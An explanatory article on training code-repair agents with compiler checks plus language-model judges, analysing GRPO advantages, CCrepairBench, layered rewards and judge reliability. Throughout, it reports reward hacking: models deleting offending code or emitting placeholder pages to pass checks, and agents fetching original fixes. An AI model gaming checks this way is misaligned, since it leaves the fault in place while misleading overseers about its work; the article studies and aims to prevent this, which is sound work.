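# Combining automated checks with language-model judges to reward real fixes

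## Why passing a check does not show that a fault is fixed

AI agents that repair software are language models that use tools to read files, edit code and run commands. Developers usually score an agent's work with an automated check, a program that returns pass or fail, such as a compiler, a test suite or a health probe that tests whether a running service still responds. Checks take little compute and give consistent results, but a check can pass while the fault remains. Some training and evaluation systems therefore add a judge, a second language model that reads the agent's work and assesses whether it removed the fault.

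Suppose a C++ file does not compile because a function that computes an invoice total uses an undeclared variable for the tax rate. An agent can declare the variable and give it the right value, or it can delete the function. If nothing else in the program calls the function, the compiler accepts both versions. Declaring the variable is a genuine fix because it removes the fault and keeps the behaviour the programmer intended. Deleting the function is a shortcut fix, which makes the check pass but removes that behaviour. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) call this a trivial deletion in *CCrepairBench*, a study of C++ compilation repair. They rewarded a small model only for producing code that compiled, and it came to delete code in nearly all of its successful repairs.

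### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes complete attempts at a task. A program or a person gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the policy a correct answer. When the reward comes from an automated check, a pass usually earns 1 and a failure 0, and the algorithm receives only that number. Declaring the variable and deleting the function both earn 1, so training can make either more likely.

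A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. Under GRPO the policy attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the average reward of the group takes the place of that prediction. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

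A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here R is the attempt's reward, and the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in that attempt more likely in future if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the group mean equals that reward, so R minus the mean is zero and every attempt has an advantage of zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy therefore learns nothing from these rewards. As Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, the policy has no success to imitate when all eight attempts fail, and no failure to move away from when all eight succeed.

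They also proved how the size of the update depends on the mix of passes and failures in a group. If k of G attempts pass, the standard deviation σ is √(k(G − k)) / G. A passing attempt then has an advantage of (G − k) / (Gσ), and a failing one has −k / (Gσ). Averaged over the group, the update is σ × (mean direction of the passing attempts − mean direction of the failing ones), where the direction of an attempt is the change in parameters that would make it more likely. With eight attempts, σ is 0.5 when four pass, about 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all or none do.

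Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a task the policy solves half the time, but 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

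The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more tasks until the batch holds only groups with both passes and failures. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, this requires extra generation, because the model has already produced the attempts that the filter discards. For repair agents the extra computation is large, since each attempt takes many model calls and tool runs. Discarding groups also wastes information. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that one failed attempt may have located the relevant code and gathered useful evidence while another achieved little, yet both score zero.

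Comparing attempts within a group does not prevent shortcut fixes. If all eight attempts delete the broken function, all eight compile, and the reward does nothing to discourage deletion. If seven attempts fail to compile and the eighth deletes the function, the deletion scores best and gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for a pass in an evenly split group. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, enlarges advantages where nearly all attempts agree. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare shortcut on a hard task the first time the policy produces it.

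### Faults and their symptoms

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that everyday speech might call errors. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, as when an online shop stops taking orders. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

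*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that deal with service outages, adopts this vocabulary and includes a scenario in which the symptoms can stop while the fault remains. A hotel-booking application is set to time out connections after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. Under heavy load, brief processor stress makes requests time out and retry all at once, and the retries keep the application down after the stress has ended. The settings are the fault, and the timeouts are symptoms. An operator who cuts off traffic for a while may well stop the retries. A health probe would then pass, but the settings would still be there to cause the same problem in the next surge.

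Avizienis and colleagues define restoration as the return from incorrect to correct service, without mentioning the fault. An automated check is similarly limited to what the software does, so a pass means only that no failure appeared under the conditions the check's author chose. Determining whether the fault that caused the failure is gone usually requires reading the change itself.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

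A patch that fails to compile cannot be a genuine fix, but compiling does not prove that a patch is one. Compiling is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call this kind of signal weak feedback, and they say its problem is incompleteness rather than noise. The compiler may be perfectly reliable about whether code compiles, but a patch that compiles may still delete code that the program needs, insert a stub (a placeholder that skips the real work), or route execution around the part that fails.

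The problem is older than language models. Researchers in automated program repair distinguish a plausible patch, which passes all the available tests, from a correct one. Because tests describe only part of the intended behaviour, a plausible patch can still fail a test outside the suite, as *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes a study of three early repair tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Their plausible patches far outnumbered the correct ones, and most of the plausible patches amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. The study's researchers then built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality.

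Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. In that same examination, every correct patch also amounted to a deletion. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from PHP, where Kali disabled an if statement that the developers removed in their own fix. A judge that treated every deletion as cheating would have rejected this correct repair.

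Current models often make the opposite mistake and keep code that should be removed. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' own repair in each task. The researchers supplemented the original tests with a check that fails if a particular piece of unwanted code is still present. Of 136 attempts by four models, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the added check. The lower figure may exclude some genuine fixes, because a different repair could keep the code and still behave correctly, but the gap shows that the original tests did little to check for removal.

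Ebrahimi and colleagues also cite a review by project maintainers of 296 agent-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted them at a rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Their reasons for rejecting changes included verbosity and departures from the project's conventions, so the gap reflects more than unfixed faults.

### When the check and the judge disagree

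A check or a judge makes a false accept when it approves wrong work, and a false reject when it refuses correct work. When compilation is the check on a repair, a shortcut fix that compiles is a false accept. False rejects also occur, even when a correct fix should in principle pass the check. Li and colleagues had to deal with compilations that timed out or that the operating system killed for lack of memory, neither of which shows whether the repair is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026), an account of how the makers of the Qwen language models reward coding agents, describes tests that hard-code a typographical error as the expected output, so an agent that spelled the word correctly would fail.

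In training, false accepts reinforce wrong behaviour, while false rejects penalise right behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The Qwen team treat reward hacking as a special case of the false accept and use the term only for agents that actively exploit a leak, for instance by retrieving the original fix from the internet. The broader definition above also covers the deleted function, regardless of why the model deleted it.

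With a judge beside the check, every attempt lands in one of four combinations:

| Check | Judge | Plainest reading | What else may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Accepts | The agent made a genuine fix. | The fault remains, and both the check and the judge missed it. |
| Pass | Rejects | The agent made a shortcut fix. | The fix is genuine, and the judge did not recognise it, perhaps because it deletes code or differs from the repair that the judge expected. |
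| Fail | Accepts | The change looks right and does not work. | The fix is genuine, and the check failed for an unrelated reason such as a timeout or a badly written test. |
| Fail | Rejects | The fault remains. | The fix is genuine, and both signals refused it. |

Agreement between the two signals is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often share a source. The Qwen team build their tasks from merged changes to real projects, splitting each change into a repair and the tests that came with it. If a judge then compares an agent's work with that same repair, the tests and the judge can both reject a valid alternative because the original developers never considered it. Some designs also never produce cases for all four rows. Li and colleagues consult their judge only after a successful compilation, so there is no verdict on a patch whose compilation the system killed. They remove such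 attempts from training instead of scoring them as failures.

### What a judge does beside a check

Designers have given judges quite different jobs:

- Sun and colleagues make the judge's approval the condition for any reward, so an attempt that it does not call a genuine fix earns nothing, even if it compiles.
- Li and colleagues pay an extra reward, on top of the one for compiling, when the judge finds the repair correct.
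- Wu and colleagues let the tests decide success and use the judge to rank attempts with the same test result, which restores differences inside groups that would otherwise teach nothing.
- The Qwen team screen tasks with a judge and drop those whose instructions are unclear or whose tests do not match the instructions.
- They also monitor attempts, looking through the record of what the agent did for illegitimate routes to a pass.

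Developers also use these two signals to evaluate models without training on the scores. Sun and colleagues report both the share of repairs that compile and the share that the judge classifies as genuine. For Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, these shares are 88.4% and 78.7%. If the judge is right, the compile rate alone would overstate the model's success by almost ten points, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's classifications may be inaccurate. Clark and colleagues use a judge to score the agent's written diagnosis of an outage and a program to check whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

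Evaluators do not have to combine the two signals into a single number, as a training algorithm must. They can also use unanimous results, since eight failures out of eight are a score of zero. Mistakes do less damage in evaluation because a false accept only overstates a score, while in training it changes the model, which then produces more work of the kind wrongly accepted. The difference narrows when developers test many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, because they are then selecting for whatever the check and the judge accept.

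## Compiler errors: reward only for fixes that a judge calls genuine

In September 2025, Sun and colleagues at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and China's National University of Defense Technology published CCrepairBench. It combines a dataset of C++ programs that do not compile, a procedure for scoring repairs, and a method for training small models on the scores. A repair earns a reward only if a judge classifies it as genuine. The model being trained has no tools. It receives a broken program and the compiler's error message, and outputs a corrected program in a single answer.

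### Making programs that fail to compile

The researchers started from Microsoft's documentation for its Visual Studio compiler, which lists and explains the compiler's error messages and gives code examples for some. Many examples were fragments, so a language model added the missing parts, such as a main function, to make the documented error the only reason compilation failed. The resulting examples were accurate but too few, so Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote many more programs for each type of error. The researchers compiled each program, had the same model compare the compiler's actual message with the intended error, and kept the program only if the two matched. Finally, they removed error types that only Microsoft's compiler reports, because they check repairs with GCC, a different compiler.

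Most of this code never belonged to a real project, and the scoring uses no tests, so the judge has to infer the intended behaviour from the broken program. Code is also more likely to compile after a deletion here than in a large project, where removing a function often breaks other files that call it.

### How the gate works

GCC supplies a pass or a fail. The judge, which Sun and colleagues describe only as a powerful model with, for example, 72 billion parameters, reads the broken code, the compiler's error and the proposed repair. It then picks one of four classes:

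- **Genuine fix:** the repair resolves the error and preserves the original logic and functionality.
- **Trivial deletion:** the repair removes the offending code and loses functionality.
- **Excessive modification:** the repair changes code beyond the scope of the error and may introduce side effects.
- **Invalid fix:** the repair does not correct the error, or it introduces new ones.

The reward R has two parts:

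R = S_judge + S_compile

S_judge = 0.5 if the verdict is "genuine fix", and 0 otherwise

S_compile = 0.5 if S_judge > 0 and the code compiles, and 0 otherwise

A repair that the judge calls genuine earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and 0.5 if it does not. Every other repair earns 0, even if it compiles.

Giving 0.5 to code that does not compile is odd, since the task is to make the code compile. By the judge's own definitions, a repair that leaves the error in place or adds a new one is invalid, so most of these half rewards must go to repairs the judge wrongly accepted. GRPO can give them as much influence as full rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If seven attempts earn nothing and the eighth earns 0.5, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1. On a hard program where no attempt satisfies both the judge and the compiler,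 training would push the policy towards whichever broken repair the judge had approved. Requiring successful compilation for any reward would prevent this without extra computation, because GCC has to run anyway.

The gate also makes false rejections more harmful. A repair that compiles and works but also tidies a few neighbouring lines may count as an excessive modification, in which case it earns the same reward as a deletion.

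### Results with the full reward

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using GRPO with eight attempts per program. Its compile rate rose from 63.9% to 81.9%, and the share of repairs that the judge called genuine rose from 49.9% to 70.8%. For comparison, they also used supervised learning to train the original model to imitate about 14,000 repairs written by Qwen3-32B. That version scored between the original and GRPO-trained models on both measures.

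| Version of the 1.5B model | Compiles | Judge says genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Supervised learning | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 for the verdict | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.9 for the verdict | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.1 for the verdict | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for the verdict | 97.0% | 0.9% |

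The trained model roughly matches Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is nine times larger and scores 78.3% and 71.1%. However, only the smaller model was trained specifically for this task, using programs from the same dataset. The method also raised the genuine-fix rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 32.8% to 58.2%.

Most of the improvement came from code compiling more often. The gap between the compile rate and the genuine-fix rate shrank only from 14.0 to 11.1 points. The judge made a much larger difference by preventing the behaviour in the table's last row.

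### Training without the judge

To find out what the judge contributed, Sun and colleagues tried rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for a "genuine fix" verdict instead of 0.5, out of a maximum total reward of 1. With the reward at 0, 97.0% of the model's repairs compiled, but only 0.9% were genuine. Of the repairs that compiled, 96% trivially deleted the offending code. Before this training, the model had genuinely fixed half of the programs, so rewarding compilation alone trained an existing ability out of it.

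Errors by the judge can hardly explain this. The judge's verdicts did not affect the reward in this run, so training did not reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judge would also have to be wrong about nearly every repair, even though it is fairly easy to tell whether code has disappeared by comparing two short programs.

The run cannot have used the reward as published, though. The formula adds the compile bonus only if S_judge is above zero. With no reward for the verdict, S_judge is always zero, so every attempt in every group would have received zero, and the model would have learned nothing and stayed near its starting rates. If the training program instead checked the verdict itself, it would have rewarded only genuine fixes that compile, which would not teach deletion. The result makes sense only if the researchers removed this condition and rewarded any successful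 compilation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training without a judge, but little evidence about how large the judge's share of the reward should be.

The run at 0.1 is harder to interpret. Both rates fell far below those of the untrained model, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why. With the gate, a genuine fix would earn 0.1, or 1 if it also compiled, which should encourage compiling. Without the gate, a deletion that compiles would earn 0.9, and the compile rate should have risen sharply, as it did at 0. Neither version of the reward would explain a compile rate of 33.5%. Deletion does not explain the drop either, because the genuine-fix rate was more than four-fifths of the compile rate, about the same proportion as after supervised learning. Training may have become unstable, but the researchers give only one result per setting, so we can't tell whether a second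 run would also have collapsed.

At 0.9 the results were almost the same as at 0.5, although a repair could now earn nine-tenths of the reward without compiling. Presumably the judge approved few repairs that failed to compile, or the policy did not learn to produce them. The compile bonus seems to have mattered little once the judge's verdict determined most of the reward.

*Kevin* (2025), an account of training models to write programs for graphics processors, suggests part of the reason deletion took over so completely. An early, smaller model in that project often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When a model cannot produce correct programs, the copies are likely to be the only attempts with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforces them strongly. The same could have happened with deletion on the C++ programs that the 1.5B model could rarely repair. On easier programs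 a real repair also earned the reward, but deletion was probably safer, since a real repair can go wrong in many ways.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, saw a similar collapse at Amazon when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web pages. With a reward based only on a compiler and a linter (a program that flags suspect code), about 74% of the pages compiled. But the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton followed by repeated or placeholder text, which produced a blank page. Adding a judge that read the code restored the pages' quality. They studied writing code rather than repairing it and ran most configurations only once, but the shortcut appeared with a different programming language, model and research team.

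### Measuring success with the training judge

Sun and colleagues define the genuine-fix rate of 70.8% by their judge's verdicts, and the same kind of verdicts supplied the reward. The deletion result does not have this weakness. If the judge tends to approve repairs that replace an undeclared name with any declared name of the right type, a policy that learns to make such repairs will earn more reward and a higher genuine-fix rate, even if the repairs are wrong. The compile rate does not depend on the judge, but a model can raise it by deleting code. So neither measure can show how much of the 20.9-point gain consists of genuine fixes.

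In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies later checked the same answers. With a weak training judge, many of the criteria it newly started to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members, and that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. These percentages do not carry over to CCrepairBench, because a long medical answer probably offers more ways to satisfy a judge than a short C++ repair does, but they show that a training judge's scores can rise even when many of its judgments are wrong.

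The effect can also be modest. In *Autorubric* (2026), the trained model's score rose by 0.039 when the same judge was used for training and evaluation, and by 0.023 when a different judge was used for evaluation. The second judge graded newly generated answers, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The obvious remedy is a second judge that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a widening gap between their grades as a sign of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues also used a different judge for evaluation, although both judges came from Anthropic, and they showed the second one only pictures of the finished pages. For CCrepairBench, a second judge would only need to grade the existing repairs.

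Sun and colleagues also evaluated the trained models without a judge, using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks scored by unit tests, and stricter versions of both. The 1.5B model's scores changed by two points or less, with a slight drop on one of the four tests. The 0.5B model gained about 16 points on all four. These tests measure writing new code, so they cannot confirm the repair results, but the smaller model's gains make it unlikely that it learned only to satisfy the judge.

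Human checks of compiler repairs give a less flattering picture of what compiling means. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, collected 200 real compilation errors from four large C and C++ projects and had people decide whether each repair that compiled also did what the developers intended. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced 146 repairs that compiled, of which 82 were correct. The table compares two of the models that both studies tested:

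| Model | CCrepairBench: compiles / judge says genuine | ComBench: compiles / people say correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.6% / 74.5% | 40.0% / 21.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% / 77.2% | 49.5% / 24.5% |

In CCrepairBench, the genuine-fix rate is about nine-tenths of the compile rate. In ComBench, only about half of the repairs that compiled were correct. But ComBench's real errors are harder, with an average of 204 dependent files each, and its human reviewers required repairs to match the developers' intent. The difference therefore does not show that the CCrepairBench judge is lenient.

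Such a judge might miss a bad repair like one GPT-5 made in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The code used an undeclared error constant and, according to a nearby comment, the other party's key was probably weak. GPT-5 replaced the constant with a generic one for internal errors. The code then compiled, but it would send a misleading alert. The repair deleted nothing and changed only one name, and none of the judge's three classes for bad repairs clearly describes it.

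### Comparing the judge with five experts

To test their judge against people, Sun and colleagues had five experts sort 100 repairs into the four classes and used the most common class for each repair as the standard answer. The judge scored 0.602 against these answers. When each expert's labels served in turn as the standard, the other experts scored 0.592. Random guessing would score 0.25. The researchers conclude that the judge is a reliable substitute for human experts.

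The scores are macro F1 scores. For a single class, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that the judge finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the four classes' scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With only 100 repairs, a few verdicts in a rare class can move the average by more than 0.01, the gap between the judge and the experts.

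The comparison also favours the judge. A vote among five experts cancels some of their individual mistakes, so the winning label is easier to match than any one expert's label. Suppose each expert picks the right class 76% of the time, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. Two experts would then agree on about 59% of repairs, but a sixth expert of equal skill would agree with the vote on about 72%. A judge that agreed with the vote on only 60% would be right about 63% of the time, well below the experts. These are simple agreement rates, not F1 scores, and real experts tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which would narrow the difference. Still, a judge that scores 0.602 beside the experts' 0.592 could be clearly worse than a typical expert.

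*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with everyone who remains. A statistical test then decides whether the model does at least about as well as the person, after a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people. The method needs three or more people and 50 to 100 items, so the labels from the five experts would have been enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which extends the method to cases where different people label different items, reports that language models passed in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

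An agreement of 0.592 among experts is low, which suggests that the four classes have unclear boundaries or that many of the repairs were hard to classify. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a judge can look good when people disagree. If two people give an item different labels, any third label, even a random one, agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. In one of the paper's datasets, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a model agreed with the human majority slightly better than people agreed among themselves (0.72 against 0.70 on a measure corrected for chance). Yet on the items where all the people had chosen the same label, the model chose a different one 11% of the time. The equivalent figure for CCrepairBench would be the judge's error rate on repairs that all five experts classified alike.

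Higher agreement among the experts would not have settled the matter either, because people can agree closely and still be measuring something other than what the researcher wants to know. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', although the crowdworkers were consistent with one another.

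For a judge that acts as a gate, the four-class score also answers the wrong question. Confusing a trivial deletion with an excessive modification lowers the F1 score but changes no reward, since both earn nothing. Training depends on how often a "genuine fix" verdict is right and how often the judge withholds it from a correct repair, and Sun and colleagues report neither rate. (Later studies of judges, in other settings, do measure such errors.)

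The experts' labels could also have tested the main result directly. According to the paper's appendix, the trained model wrote the 100 repairs that the experts classified. The share they called genuine would therefore give a human estimate of the model's success rate, accurate to within about nine percentage points, to compare with the judge's 70.8%, but the researchers published only the agreement scores.

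## Failed builds: half reward for compiling, full reward for a correct repair

The judge in CCrepairBench has to infer from a broken program what the programmer intended. When a build fails in a company's own repository, a developer usually repairs it eventually, and that repair is better evidence of the intent. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO*, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Sun Yat-sen University and the technology company Tencent gave such repairs to a judge as references. A repair that compiles earns half the reward even if the judge rejects it.

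The policy, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, works as an agent on C and C++ repositories from an internal build system. It has up to 50 steps in an isolated container, where it can edit files, run shell commands, compile the code, keep a task list and declare the repair finished. The median repository has 1,339 source files and about 308,000 lines of code, but the median reference repair changes three lines in one file.

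The training tasks have no tests, so the compiler is the only automated check. It can rule out a repair but can't confirm one, so the judge has to decide whether a repair that compiles is correct.

### Turning commits into reference repairs

A developer's commit is a poor reference answer because it often mixes the fix with new features, refactoring or style changes, and a judge might reject an agent's three-line repair for leaving those out. Li and colleagues therefore gave a language model the compiler's error and the developer's changes, and asked it to keep only the lines that the fix needs. The model could drop lines but not add, rewrite or reorder them. A script then applied the reduced patch and rebuilt the code. If that failed, the model made a second, more cautious attempt, and if that also failed, the script used the original commit.

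The researchers started with 12,618 failed builds. They removed duplicates, unsuitable cases, repairs they could not verify, and training tasks that were too easy. This left 1,510 builds, 1,110 for training and 400 for testing.

The rebuild shows only that the reduced patch compiles. The model may have dropped a line that the program needs to behave correctly but not to compile, and the judge could then reject an agent's repair that includes it. The researchers also discarded repairs that only delete code, because these more often reflect refactoring than error repair. But some deletions are real fixes, as the PHP example showed, and a policy trained on these tasks gets less practice at making them.

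### The layered reward

The reward has two parts:

R = r_compile + r_semantic

r_compile = 0.5 if the code compiles, and 0 otherwise

r_semantic = 0.5 if the code compiles and the judge finds the repair equivalent to the reference, and 0 otherwise

An attempt therefore earns 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge, a large Chinese model called Kimi-K2.5, reads the compiler's error, the agent's patch and the developer's reference repair. It then decides whether the two patches do the same thing, even if their code differs. It is instructed to look for the same output from the same input and to ignore any unrelated changes left in the reference.

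The judge reads a patch only after it compiles, so a patch that does not compile cannot earn half the reward through the judge's mistake, as it can in CCrepairBench. If the judge returns no usable verdict after several tries, the attempt keeps the 0.5 it earned for compiling.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the half reward. A shortcut can never earn as much as a genuine fix, and early in training, when correct repairs are rare, the policy can still learn from the difference between code that compiles and code that does not.

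### One group under three reward rules

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one broken build. Three do not compile, three compile because they delete the offending code, and two are genuine fixes. The judge classifies them all correctly. Under the layered reward the attempts earn 3.5 in total, so the group mean is 0.4375, and the standard deviation is 0.390. A deletion then has an advantage of (0.5 − 0.4375) / 0.390, or +0.16. The table compares this with two simpler rules:

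| Reward rule | Does not compile | Deletion | Genuine fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-only: 1 for any repair that compiles | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Strict: 1 only if the repair compiles and the judge accepts it | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Layered: 0, 0.5 or 1 | −1.12 | +0.16 | +1.44 |

The compile-only rule gives a deletion the same reward as a genuine fix, while the strict rule gives it the same reward as code that does not compile. The layered rule rewards all three outcomes differently, but it still makes deletion slightly more likely.

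On a harder build, five of eight attempts might fail to compile and the other three might compile only by deleting code. The strict rule gives every attempt zero, so the policy learns nothing. The layered rule gives each deletion an advantage of +1.29, the same as the compile-only rule. Lowering the reward for compiling from 0.5 to 0.1 would not change this advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

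A short calculation shows when the layered reward encourages deletion. Let f be the number of attempts that fail to compile, g the number of genuine fixes, and d the number of deletions. A deletion's advantage is positive if 0.5 is above the group mean:

0.5 > (0.5d + g) / (f + d + g), which simplifies to f > g

Regardless of the number of deletions, training reinforces deletion when more attempts fail to compile (f) than are genuine fixes (g), and discourages it when genuine fixes outnumber the failures. If compiling earned c instead of 0.5, training would reinforce deletion when c > g / (f + g). With a smaller c, fewer genuine fixes would be enough to discourage deletion, but a group would still need at least one.

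### When partial credit helps

The condition f > g holds at the start of training on a difficult task, when partial credit is supposed to help. Partial credit does help if the half-rewarded attempts are close to genuine fixes. For example, an agent that finds the right file and declares the missing variable, but gives it the wrong value, has completed most of a genuine fix, and making that attempt more likely brings the policy closer to a correct repair. If the agent instead deletes the function that uses the variable, the policy learns little that would help it produce a genuine fix. The layered reward gives both attempts 0.5, so training reinforces whichever one the policy already tends to produce.

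Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a simplified model in which the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. The score of a common, mediocre output can therefore grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one, even though the excellent one has the larger advantage. They prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, rewarding the mediocre one can delay learning arbitrarily long. The delay may disappear if the two outputs are similar, since reinforcing one then also reinforces the other.

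They also tested partial credit with GRPO on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two formatting constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up satisfying only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with a large gap in difficulty, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

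Compiling is usually much easier than repairing correctly, which makes the layered reward risky on hard builds. If the policy genuinely fixes a build in one attempt out of fifty, 85% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no genuine fix. Any of those groups with both deletions and compile failures will push the policy towards deletion. Partial credit is safer on builds where the policy already produces some genuine fixes, or where its failed repairs are mostly near misses. A judge could also separate near misses from deletions, as the four classes in CCrepairBench partly do, so that only near misses receive half reward.

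Partial credit has also had discouraging results in studies of writing code, where it usually means a reward for passing some of the tests. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a reward equal to the share of tests passed did worse than GRPO with a plain pass/fail reward, especially on harder benchmarks, unless it was corrected for the difficulty and distribution of the tests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that partial credit made the reward smoother during training but did not raise the final solve rate.

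Another remedy is to make more attempts at each task. If the policy solves a task one time in twenty, 81% of groups of 32 attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 34% of groups of eight. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with groups of 32 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The model completed 79.5% of the test tasks when trained with an all-or-nothing reward and 77.7% when the reward was the share of tests passed. The difference is small and comes from one training run per version, but it suggests that partial credit adds little when groups are large. Groups of 32 require four times as many attempts per task as groups of eight, which matters when each attempt involves compiling a large repository.

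Even Pu and colleagues gave some partial credit when they applied the method to software repair. An attempt received −0.2 if it crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 if its patch failed the tests. When no attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO then reinforces submitting a wrong patch, for the same reason that it favours deletion on a hard build.

### What the training runs show

Li and colleagues trained the policy with the layered reward alone for 239 training steps, then added a score for each step of an attempt. Accuracy, the share of repairs that compile and satisfy the judge, rose from 0.385 to 0.535 on the 400 test tasks.

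A separate run used the compile-only reward from the beginning. The compile rate jumped early and then fell back, while accuracy stagnated or declined slightly. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts but do not say how many repairs deleted code. The policy did not collapse into deletion as completely as the small model in CCrepairBench, possibly because it was much larger and worked in real repositories, where deletions compile less often.

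To test the middle level of the reward, the researchers took the model at step 239 and continued training it separately under the layered and strict rules. Final accuracy was 0.480 with the layered reward and 0.475 with the strict one, a difference of two repairs on 400 tasks. Other measures favoured the layered reward more clearly. Under it, 87.75% of repairs compiled, against 84.25% under the strict rule, and 79.1% of file edits succeeded, against 71.7%.

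The researchers conclude that layered rewards support stable training. Their experiment provides little evidence about early learning, however, because both versions had already gone through 239 steps of layered training. By then the model's repairs compiled on 88.8% of the test tasks and were correct on 44.5%. At those rates, an average group of eight attempts includes about one that fails to compile and three or four genuine fixes, so the layered reward discourages shortcuts almost as much as the strict one does. A strict run starting from the untrained model would show whether the half reward for compiling helps when genuine fixes are rare. The published runs each took between 89 and 164 hours, which may be why each version was run only once.

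### Scoring the steps without changing the reward

Because every token in an attempt has the same advantage, an agent that reads a file six times before making the right edit is rewarded as much for the rereading as for the edit. In the second stage, Li and colleagues had Kimi-K2.5 give each step a score from 0 to 1, based on whether it moved towards the reference repair and whether it produced new information. The training program then divides each score by the attempt's average, weighted by the number of tokens in each step:

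weight of step i = s_i / average score

Suppose a genuine fix has three equally long steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average score is 0.6, so the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If the attempt's advantage is +1.44, the steps get advantages of +2.16, +1.44 and +0.72, which still average +1.44.

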